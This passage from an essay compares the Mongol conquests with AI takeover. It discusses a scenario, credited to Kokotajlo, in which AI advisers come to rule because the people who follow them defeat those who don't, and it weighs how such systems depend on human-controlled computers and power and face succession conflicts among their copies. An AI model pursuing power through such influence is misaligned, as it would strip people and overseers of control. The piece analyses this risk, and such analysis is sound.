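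The Mongols also had plenty of horses, and bows as good as their neighbours', before they had a united army. AI systems depend on computers, electricity and access that people control, and unity wouldn't by itself give them these things. Kokotajlo suggests that they might not need to seize them, because people who followed AI advisers could defeat those who didn't, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers. The Mongols took cities with the help of Chinese engineers and governed through Chinese lords, though unlike the AI advisers, they supplied the cavalry themselves.

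Finally, the Mongols were loyal to Chinggis Khan and then to his family, whose members fought over the throne. AI models don't age, but companies replace them often, and a new model may not have the same aims as the last. Copies loyal to one person would still face a succession when that person died. They might at least agree about what that person had meant, which Chinggis Khan's grandsons could not. But if two heirs each controlled some of the copies and gave them opposing orders, the copies might fight each other despite their common training.
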